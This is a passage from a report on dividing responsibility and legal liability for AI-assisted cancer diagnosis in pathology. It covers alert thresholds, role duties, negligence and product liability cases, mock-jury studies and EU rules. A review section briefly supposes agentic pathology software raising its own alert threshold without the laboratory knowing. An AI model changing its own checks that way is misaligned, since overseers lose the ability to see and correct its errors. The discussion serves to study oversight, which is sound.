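Blame plausibly depends on the power to prevent an error, but only when prevention would not impose unreasonable burdens, including on other patients. A developer could prevent every software error by selling nothing, and a urologist could miss fewer cancers by taking a hundred biopsy cores from every patient, but neither should be blamed for not doing so. People can also make themselves unable to prevent errors. A pathologist who skips the training, or a hospital director who never asks for the test results, should not escape blame by pleading ignorance.

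Finding out who had the power is often difficult. *From model failure to system harm*, a proposal for investigating AI incidents, notes that studies of marketed products often cannot isolate the AI's contribution to an event. In the blurred-scan case, an investigator would need the original image, the AI output, the technician's decision and some idea of how many competent pathologists would have found the cancer anyway. Hindsight makes this harder, because a tiny focus of cancer looks obvious once someone has circled it.

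Sharing responsibility can make people less careful. The technician may check a scan less carefully because the pathologist will look at it, while the pathologist may assume that the technician has already rejected bad scans. Assigning each task to a named person reduces this risk. Finding out how clinicians behave when told they are responsible requires experiments.

A company could also write a contract that makes the hospital responsible for monitoring the software and then withhold the data the hospital needs to do it. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has yet to respond in full. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts to set out the risk controls that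 each party has promised, so that frontline staff are not left with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Whether contracts achieve this will depend on hospitals' bargaining power.

The power to prevent errors is a good basis for assigning duties in advance. After an error, it is fairer to judge people by whether they did what their role required and had the means to do it than by whether they could conceivably have prevented the harm.

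### What pathologists and other groups say

Pathologists seem willing to take responsibility for an AI-assisted diagnosis under certain conditions. Most of the pathologists King and colleagues interviewed did not mind that the software's reasoning was hidden, as long as a proper evaluation had shown it to be accurate and useful. Several said that pathologists are black boxes too, since experienced ones may find it hard to explain how they recognise a disease. One said that once a department has identified the software's weak points and found a way to deal with each, a pathologist would feel comfortable to "still have the ownership of that diagnosis".

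Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology*, interviewed 15 pathologists, 7 laboratory technicians and 2 computer scientists at two Dutch university hospitals. Some thought software should eventually make straightforward diagnoses automatically, while others wanted it only to screen images and suggest a diagnosis. Those who had no part in developing the software or deciding whether to introduce it tended to wait and see. Their lack of involvement fits poorly with the idea that whoever signs the report controls the whole process. Drogt and colleagues recommended that departments take time to consider how roles and responsibilities will change.

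Both studies are better evidence of what participants expected from AI than of their experience using it. Only 4 of the 20 English consultants used digital slides to report cases, and all 20 worked for hospital organisations in a partnership developing pathology AI. In the Dutch study, 24 of the 45 people invited took part, between June 2020 and February 2021. Most knew only the tools that their departments expected to introduce soon. Pathologists who have since dealt with hundreds of alerts might feel differently about being responsible for the result.

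In the British consultation, respondents' views partly reflected their roles. The MHRA reports that patients wanted a human clinician to check decisions involving AI, healthcare professionals wanted to keep clinical accountability, and healthcare providers stressed clear organisational responsibility. Respondents broadly supported sharing responsibility but did not agree on who should be liable for harm. Some named the professional using the software, others the provider or the manufacturer. People chose whether to respond, so the consultation cannot show how common each view is among pathologists or the public.

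In its response to the same consultation, the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) called for responsibility and liability to be clearly divided among manufacturers, providers and clinicians. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution* makes a similar request on behalf of three British organisations.

### The duties of each role

Professional guidance already covers much of what happens before a laboratory starts using the software. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires a full validation even if the FDA has authorised the product. The *Swiss digital pathology recommendations* similarly call for each institute to validate even certified software under conditions close to its daily work, and again after a significant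 change. An interview in The Pathologist about the Digital Pathology Association's guidance adds that laboratories should validate the scanner and the AI separately. Otherwise, staff may blame the software for errors caused by a poor image.

Someone must also decide how the software fits into ordinary work. In *Who Decides How AI Enters Pathology?* (Allerton, 2026), the pathologist Liron Pantanowitz recommends defining when staff can rely on the AI, when they can disregard it and how to handle disagreements. A pathologist cannot settle these questions alone in the middle of a case.

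The Royal College of Pathologists expects pathologists to ensure that the software is robustly evaluated before use and adequately monitored afterwards. But the College also complains that pathologists cannot get independent performance data, which makes this expectation hard to meet. A duty to evaluate is reasonable for a department with time, money and access to the developer's results, but much less so for a single pathologist who has only the developer's sales material.

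The table extends this guidance to per-case monitoring. The division of alert duties is a proposal, based on who can most easily prevent each kind of error.

| Who | Duties in ordinary use | Duties around alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Match samples to patients; check scans; rescan images or repair slides | Resolve alerts about image quality; pass all others to the pathologist |
| Laboratory director | Validate the software locally; decide how staff use it; revalidate after changes | Approve the threshold; name who answers each kind of alert; review false alarms and missed errors |
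| Pathologist | Examine the slides; assess the AI output; report any doubts; sign out | Answer alerts about the diagnosis before sign-out; record the reason for overriding one |
| Treating physician | Supply the patient's history and scan results; question a report that does not fit them | Act on any doubt that the pathologist reports |
| Hospital | Choose suitable products; provide training, staff and time; investigate harm | Allow time for answering alerts; make sure that the laboratory keeps usable records |
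| Developer | Test on varied slides; disclose weaknesses; correct known faults | Report how many errors the monitor misses at each threshold; announce any change to it |

Some of these duties overlap on purpose. Both the technician and the pathologist should notice a badly blurred image, and neither can excuse missing it by blaming the other. But the treating urologist should not have to judge an unexplained alert in the pathology report, because only the pathologist has the slides and the training to interpret it.

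A hospital can fill in every row of such a table and still leave staff without help. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on software that writes up medical consultations, found that organisations approve the product while clinicians remain responsible for the final record. The organisations' rules often did not specify what support a clinician would get in an individual consultation. That software does not diagnose disease, but the same could easily happen with alerts if a hospital approves a monitor and only tells pathologists to use their judgement.

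### Who sets the threshold, answers the alert and keeps the record

A monitor typically scores how doubtful each AI output is and issues an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. The developer can measure this trade-off, but the laboratory has to deal with the missed errors and false alarms, so it makes sense for the laboratory director to approve the threshold after consulting the pathologists who will answer the alerts. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of software that can carry out several steps by itself, cites a proposal that practitioners should help set limits on automatic threshold changes. Without such limits, the software could raise the threshold and issue fewer alerts without anyone in the laboratory knowing.

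Suppose a monitor checks the 1,000 AI outputs from the worked example in the first section, which included 54 false flags and 5 missed cancers. The figures for the monitor are invented:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on wrong AI outputs | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 80 | 25 |
| Wrong AI outputs without an alert | 19 | 34 |
| Correct AI outputs without an alert | 861 | 916 |

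An alert should go to a named person who can deal with it. If the image is blurred, a technician can rescan the slide. If the monitor flags the tissue as unfamiliar, the pathologist has to examine the slide again and may need an extra stain or a colleague's opinion. The pathologist should record a short reason for closing the alert, such as "crushed benign glands, confirmed on deeper slices", rather than just click a box. If the alert comes after sign-out, someone must also have the authority to call the treating physician and correct the report.

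A pathologist still has to examine the slide when there is no alert. At the lower threshold, 19 of the 880 outputs without an alert are wrong, or 2.2 percent, compared with 5.9 percent of all outputs. A hospital that wants pathologists to spend less time on cases without alerts is changing how they diagnose patients, so it should test that change first and take responsibility for the result.

The laboratory is best placed to keep the record because it has the slides, the AI output and the final report. Saraf and colleagues recommend recording the software version, scanner and staining conditions, image quality, AI output and final diagnosis. They would also record whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why they accepted or rejected it. If the laboratory uses a monitor, it also needs to record any alert, the threshold in force, and the time and content of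 the response. It should also record when there was no alert, or later investigators will not know whether the monitor found nothing or had stopped working.

The *Swiss digital pathology recommendations* propose that AI-assisted diagnoses include a version number linked to the validation protocol. An investigator could then find every patient whose diagnosis involved a faulty version. Accreditation rules already require a similar record for remote work. According to Newitt (2026), the revised checklist of the College of American Pathologists requires the patient's report to identify, by address or code, the remote site where a pathologist assessed the images.

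Detailed records can also make blame less fair. A log might show that a pathologist closed an alert after four seconds, but not that it was the sixtieth alert that day or that two colleagues were off sick. The record should include the workload and the number of recent false alarms, so that the pathologist's haste isn't the only cause anyone can prove.

### A hospital's written allocation

Few hospitals have published rules about who is responsible for what. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules at Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital in China. The hospital tried a collection of AI tools on a 26-bed ward for soft tissue injuries. The tools include a language model that suggests diagnoses in the categories of traditional Chinese medicine. Reading biopsies is very different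 work, but the rules could be adapted to a pathology laboratory.

The model's diagnosis goes through two checks. A program first compares it with structured data such as symptoms and laboratory tests, and issues an alert if the two conflict. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews the diagnosis together with the original data, whether or not there was an alert. The physician can accept, change or reject it, and must give a reason for changing it. Physicians can override any AI recommendation, while nurses can reject a suggested task but must consult a physician before overriding advice on diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override.

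If a patient is harmed, the developers are liable for a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or failure to correct a reported error. The hospital is responsible for installing the system, training staff, keeping records and ensuring that the system is used only for approved purposes. Clinicians are ultimately responsible for the final decision, and are liable if they skip the required check or override a correct recommendation. When both the AI and the clinician are wrong, the hospital's administrators, the developer and independent experts review the case together. The hospital's ethics committee approved these rules, and patients receive them as part of informed consent.

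The rules rightly make the developer's duties specific and do not let physicians skip their review when there is no alert. But they may encourage clinicians to agree with the AI. A physician who rejects a correct recommendation is liable for the harm, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation gets a joint review in which others may share the blame. Accepting the output is also less work, because physicians must give a written reason only if they change it. A fairer rule would judge both decisions by whether the physician had good grounds at the time.

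The joint review is also weak because the hospital's own AI centre helped to develop the software, so the hospital would be judging itself as both developer and user. Independent experts help only if they have access to the records and real influence over the decision. Peng and colleagues measured nurses' walking distance, time spent on documentation and patient satisfaction, among other things, but did not test whether the liability rules made care safer or led to fair decisions after an error.

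### Three cases

Three invented cases show where these ways of dividing responsibility lead to different answers.

**An alert overridden in haste.** The software rates a core as benign, but the monitor issues an alert. The pathologist closes it without looking at the slide again and signs out the case. A colleague later finds an obvious cancer. The pathologist neglected a clear duty, and a second look would have prevented the harm. On the signer's view, these facts settle who is responsible.

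If responsibility follows the power to prevent the error, the reason the pathologist was in a hurry also matters. Suppose the laboratory expected 80 cases a day from each pathologist, and 19 out of 20 alerts were false alarms. The hospital could have hired help or reduced the workload, and the laboratory director could have changed the alert threshold. Both would share the blame if they knew about the problem. But if the pathologist had plenty of time and just wanted to go home, blaming the system would be an excuse. If several experts could not find the cancer even on a second look, the pathologist still neglected a duty, but that neglect probably did not cause the harm.

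Suppose the software misses a rare cancer, the monitor gives no alert, and the pathologist examines the slide carefully but also calls it benign. If most competent pathologists would have made the same mistake, the pathologist does not deserve blame, but still has to help correct the report, explain what happened and make sure the patient learns of it.

The developer, by contrast, is to blame if it knew that its software and monitor both performed badly on this type of cancer and said nothing. If it told the hospital, the laboratory director should have warned the pathologists or kept such cases away from the software. But if nobody had noticed the weakness and reasonable testing would not have revealed it, there may be nobody to blame. Johnson's reply does not close this part of Matthias's responsibility gap.

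The patient still needs treatment and compensation, even if no one is to blame. HTN reports that the UK commission wants patients to get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard. That may not help this patient, whose pathologist met the standard. But a hospital could compensate patients for such failures without blaming anyone, and treat the payments as a known cost of using the software.

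A laboratory manager finds that alerts take too long and raises the threshold from the lower to the higher setting in the table. If each alert takes three minutes, this saves three and a half hours per 1,000 cores. It also leaves 15 more wrong outputs without an alert. If these are typical, about one is a missed cancer and the others are false flags, most of which the pathologist should recognise. A few months later, the pathologist signs out a cancer as benign after seeing a wrong AI output that would have triggered an alert at the old setting.

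Raising the threshold was not necessarily wrong. Half of the alerts are now correct instead of a third, so pathologists have more time for difficult cases and may take the alerts more seriously. The manager was at fault for making the change without testing it, getting the director's approval or telling the pathologists. The pathologists may have relied on the absence of an alert because they thought the monitor was still as sensitive as before.

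The pathologist is still responsible for how carefully they examined the slide. If the cancer was obvious, the missing alert is a weak excuse, because nobody was allowed to rely on it. If the cancer was subtle, most of the blame belongs with the manager, and with the director if nobody was supervising changes to the threshold. The developer would share the blame if the software let anyone change the threshold without recording the change. An investigator could establish most of this from a log showing who changed the threshold, when, and whom they told.

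## Who is legally liable when a patient is harmed

A hospital or company can owe a patient compensation for a missed cancer even if nobody there deserves moral blame, and a careless pathologist can owe nothing if the carelessness made no difference to the patient's outcome. The rules vary between countries, but patients mostly rely on negligence and product liability claims. In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that someone was careless. In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that a product was defective, and in some countries does not also have to prove carelessness.

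### Negligence and the standard of care

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). The duty is rarely disputed, since a pathologist owes it to every patient whose biopsy they read. Disputes are usually about breach and causation.

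A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury usually decides which to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive. English judges apply a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge can reject that professional opinion if it has no logical basis.

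Missing a cancer is therefore not always negligent. In the invented case of the blurred scan, the cancer was less than a millimetre across, and the pathologist's expert could say that many competent colleagues would have missed it. The patient's expert would do better to talk about the blur, because any competent pathologist should notice that part of a core is out of focus and ask for a new scan, however hard the cancer is to see.

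Juries may find a subtle miss hard to excuse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, they are reluctant to exonerate a specialist whose job was to find it. An AI heatmap shown in court could have the same effect. Mixing the disputed slide with ordinary cases and asking other pathologists to read them all without knowing about the lawsuit can reduce hindsight bias.

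The patient must also prove that the mistake caused an injury, which is difficult with cancer because prompt treatment might have failed too. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor mistook a lymphoma for a harmless fatty lump, which delayed treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the patient's chance of a cure had fallen from 42 to 25 percent. The patient lost, by three judges to two, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

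Many US states are more generous. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed compensation for a lost chance of surviving stomach cancer. The jury had put that chance at 37.5 percent, so the family received 37.5 percent of the full damages for the death. By the same method, the English patient would have received 17 percent (42 minus 25) of full compensation. A man with a small, slow-growing prostate cancer may have lost very little chance of survival, so even an obvious mistake may not lead to a successful claim.

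### The hospital's liability and the developer's

An employer is generally liable for the negligence of its employees at work. If a technician employed by the hospital carelessly accepts a blurred scan, the patient can sue the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. The same is true of a pathologist employed by the hospital. But many American pathologists work for independent groups, and the hospital may then argue that the group is liable instead.

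A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by buying software without testing it adequately locally, ignoring a warning from the developer, or giving pathologists too many cases to examine properly. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry body, says that in most US states healthcare providers are the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

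Product liability gives the patient a claim against the developer. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a fault in making a particular item, an unsafe design and an inadequate warning. For software, the last two matter more, since every copy is the same. In many states, a patient who alleges an unsafe design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the blurred-scan case, the alternative could be software that withholds its rating when any part of the tissue is out of focus. If the developer knew that blur made its software miss cancers and did not tell the laboratory, the patient could also allege an inadequate warning.

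A wrong AI output is not enough to prove a defect. Software that finds 95 percent of cancers misses the other 5 percent even when it works as designed, and a developer that has published this figure can argue that the laboratory knew about it when it bought the software. Developers can also argue that they only had to warn the doctor, that the doctor made the final decision, or that software is not a "product". American courts have disagreed on whether software is a product.

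FDA authorisation does not always protect the developer. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval blocks most state-law claims over devices that have passed the agency's strictest review. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Court had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Galen Second Read reached the market through the same route.

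The contract between the hospital and the developer may shift the cost again through an indemnity, a promise by one party to pay the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the pathologist and 20 percent each to the hospital and the developer. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays $400,000 and the developer pays nothing. The patient can still sue all three. However, the developer has less reason to fix its software.

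### The shortage of court decisions

It is hard to predict how courts will apply these rules to diagnostic AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts know of few established precedents in fields such as radiology. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined about 800 American lawsuits involving software and found only 51 about physical injuries. The cases involved ordinary programs as well as AI.

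In the Alabama Supreme Court case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a family sued over a death after screening with a program for detecting heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers of pathology software could make the same argument, since a pathologist signs every report. But the decision binds only courts in Alabama, and a court might rule differently on a program that labels a particular core as probably benign.

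British and Irish courts also seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to a 2020 review, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that American courts, by contrast, are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, although he was talking about AI in general.

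Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that few cases reach a published judgment because most malpractice claims end in a private settlement, and those that go to court can take years. More decisions will probably come. Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The delay was eight years for CT scans and four for MRI.

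### Mock juries and a missed finding

Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. The most relevant experiment is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports more than 1,300 participants. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which killed the patient.

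The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Some read that the radiologist had not used any. Others read that the AI had also missed the abnormality, or that it had correctly flagged it. Two further groups were told about the AI's error rate as well. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the patient's family:

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
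|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of people siding against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher than without AI for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the lung cancer. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the radiologist fared little better than without AI, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Using AI may therefore add to radiologists' legal risk if they miss something it catches, without protecting them much if it makes the same mistake.

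Jurors are right to treat the flag as relevant, because it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker when such flags are often wrong, and in the second-read example in the first section, only about one flag in ten was correct. When jurors learned the error rate, support for the patient fell by 24 points in the brain bleed case, but by less than 6 points in the lung cancer case, a drop that could have been due to chance. A defendant can't count on error rates to persuade a jury, especially when the patient has died.

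Participants read a short summary on a computer without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so a real jury might well reach a different verdict. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages because participants were randomly assigned to versions.

### Reading the scan twice

Jurors also seem to care whether a doctor reads the scan before seeing the AI output. In a later experiment in *Nature Health*, Bernstein's group gave 282 people the brain bleed case. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist missed the bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. Penn State reports that nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care after one reading, compared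 with 53 percent after two.

The result gives laboratories a legal reason to prefer a second read to a concurrent read. The experiment does not show whether participants cared about the independent first opinion or the extra effort. A radiologist who looked twice with the AI result on the screen might have impressed them equally. The second reading also takes time, and in this case it did not help the patient.

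According to Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that the public consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to a belief that the human operator controls the technology. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though here the doctor could lose money as well as reputation. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, while another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

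### American jurors and German doctors

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether the mock-jury results also matter where juries don't decide cases. Their participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The study repeated an American experiment that *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had reported with 2,000 adults.

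All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

| AI advice and dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
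|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose; physician gave it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| AI advised standard dose; physician gave another | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| AI advised another dose; physician gave it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| AI advised another dose; physician gave standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The physician in the second row received the lowest rating in every group, but had gone against both the AI and standard care. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the AI. American adults rated either dose 0.42 points lower when the AI had advised against it. German physicians rated the standard dose 0.24 points lower when the AI had advised against it, a difference that could be chance, and the other dose 0.76 points lower.

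AI therefore seems able to influence doctors when they judge a colleague, although these physicians came from four university hospitals and a real court expert would study the whole record. The case was also about treatment, whereas a pathologist deciding whether a core contains cancer has no standard answer to follow, so the experiment is weaker evidence about missed diagnoses than Bernstein's.

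If doctors expect courts to punish disagreement with AI, they may order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In 2023 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, asked that physicians' liability for AI be limited and follow current legal approaches (HIT Consultant, 2023). On 29 October 2026 it published a more detailed framework. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

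As Tanner paraphrases it, the AMA holds that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians should not have to protect patients from AI harm when they have no control over much of the software's development and use. The AMA's position is close to the view that whoever has the power to prevent an error should be responsible for it, and it would not excuse the pathologist in the blurred-scan case.

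In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible if the product's errors hurt a patient.

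The case for shielding physicians from liability is strongest when they cannot check the AI output. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. Physicians also cannot check the ten-year risk estimates from ArteraAI Prostate. But the intended use of a cancer detector includes the pathologist's own examination, and a pathologist who skips it has arguably not used the product as intended. A law would need to state this clearly, or careless doctors could use the shield to avoid liability.

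Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in an opaque product. They are less likely to welcome the AMA's idea that hospitals should be liable for harm from tools they make compulsory. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

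Developers can reasonably reply that they do not control how a hospital uses their product. If a company tests its software only as a second read and a laboratory uses it as a concurrent read, the laboratory, not the company, has created the added risk. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid extra monitoring after sale that is not based on a product's actual risk. Some companies seem willing to accept part of the liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign of things to come.

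A lawyer for patients could object that a shield removes the defendant whom patients can most easily sue. A patient can prove that a pathologist overlooked a cancer with a slide and an expert, but proving that software was defective may also require test results, earlier complaints and an expert in machine learning, which makes the case more expensive. If the developer then avoids liability because its licence left the decision to the doctor, as in Alabama, and the law protects the doctor, the patient may get nothing. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, since an insurer pays only if its customer is liable. A fair shield would also have to transfer the liability to a named organisation.

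### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue developers. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. A retrained version of a prostate program could therefore be covered even if the laboratory has used the original for years.

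The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. As in the United States, one missed cancer does not prove a defect. But a program that gives confident ratings on blurred slides might well be defective if its instructions don't warn about this.

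Patients also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases, it can be enough for the patient to show that a defect was likely. The developer can still rebut these presumptions.

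The Alabama developer's defence would be much weaker in Europe. A developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient. A pathologist's mistake that contributed to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. The developer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict this defence.

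The directive does not cover careless diagnosis, and national law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In Romania, for example, a radiologist's ordinary civil liability requires harm, fault and a causal link, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

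### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. It classes AI in most medical devices that need outside assessment, including cancer detection software, as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, recognise automation bias and override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that tells pathologists to watch for AI errors but gives them no time to do so would struggle to meet this duty.

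The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, the duties do not apply to a biopsy diagnosed in December 2026. The Act does not itself entitle an injured patient to compensation, but once the duties apply, a developer's breach of them could help a patient prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

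### An ignored alert in court

Suppose a pathologist closes an alert on a core that the software rated benign, and signs it out as benign. Two years later, the patient has advanced cancer, and the laboratory's log contains the alert and the pathologist's response. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some radiology departments already keep permanent records of AI findings with the images.

The patient's lawyer would say that the pathologist had a specific warning before sign-out and ignored it. This argument is strong because it does not rely on hindsight. Bernstein's mock-jury experiments suggest that it would also persuade jurors, although an alert differs from the AI flags in those experiments because it indicates that the AI output is doubtful, not that the core contains cancer.

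Both sides could use the monitor's error rate. In the previous section's invented example, 40 of the 120 alerts at the lower threshold were on wrong AI outputs, so the patient's lawyer could tell the jury that one alert in three was right. But in most of those 40 cases, the software had wrongly flagged benign tissue. If the monitor is equally good at catching both kinds of error, and its false alarms are spread evenly, about 75 of the alerts would be on cores that the software had rated benign, and only 3 or 4 of those cores would contain cancer. The pathologist's lawyer could therefore say that about 21 of every 22 such alerts did not reveal a missed cancer.

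That figure sounds like an excuse until someone considers the cost of looking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If answering an alert takes three minutes, the pathologist would spend a little over an hour for each missed cancer among these cores. That seems well worth the time, even though a second look would not find every cancer. Cancer is also nearly eight times as likely in a core with an alert as it is across all the cores that the software rated benign. On these figures, a high rate of false alarms is a poor defence for a pathologist who did not look at all, but a more useful one for a pathologist who looked again and remained convinced that the tissue was benign.

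The log could help that pathologist if it shows that they reopened the slide at high magnification, ordered an extra stain and wrote down why they disagreed with the alert. An expert could then defend the decision as reasonable, even though it was wrong. A log that records only a click on "dismiss" doesn't show whether the pathologist was careful.

The pathologist's lawyer could also argue that a second look would probably not have found the cancer. The Galen Second Read study gives this some support, since pathologists corrected only about a third of the positive slides they had missed, whether or not the slides were flagged. If most competent pathologists would still have called the core benign, ignoring the alert was careless but may not have caused the harm.

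The log may be a greater legal risk to the hospital than to the pathologist. If it shows that every pathologist in the department closed most alerts within seconds, the patient's lawyer could ask why nobody had investigated. The developer could point to the same entries as proof that its monitor worked and the hospital ignored it. The hospital might answer that the monitor gave so many false alarms that it was unusable.

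A log showing that the AI raised no alert gives only limited support to the pathologist's defence, because the pathologist still has a duty to examine the slide. In Bernstein's experiment, jurors were not much more forgiving when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

These arguments depend on the laboratory still having the log. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but a missed cancer can take years to be discovered. Under the new Product Liability Directive, patients generally have up to ten years after a product reaches the market to bring a claim, and up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. In the United States, a hospital that deletes records after it has reason to expect a lawsuit risks court penalties, and a judge may let the jury assume that the missing records would have hurt the hospital's case. A laboratory that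 works in the developer's cloud, as the one in Antwerp does, should make sure its contract gives it a copy of the complete log. It needs the false alarms as well as the disputed alert, because otherwise neither side can show the court how often the monitor was right.

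## How AI advice and assigned responsibility change clinicians' judgement

A pathologist who signs a report can protect the patient from a software error only by noticing it. Courts and hospital rule-makers largely assume that a careful doctor will. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. Doctors followed some of the wrong advice, and in several experiments they also ignored most of the correct advice they needed. Recent studies have looked at whether doctors do better when someone tells them who is responsible or warns them that AI makes mistakes.

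### Automation bias, anchoring and under-reliance

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. A pathologist who calls a benign core cancerous because the software flagged it makes an error of commission. The pathologist in the blurred-scan case may have made an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably harder to catch, since a false flag points to tissue that the pathologist can check.

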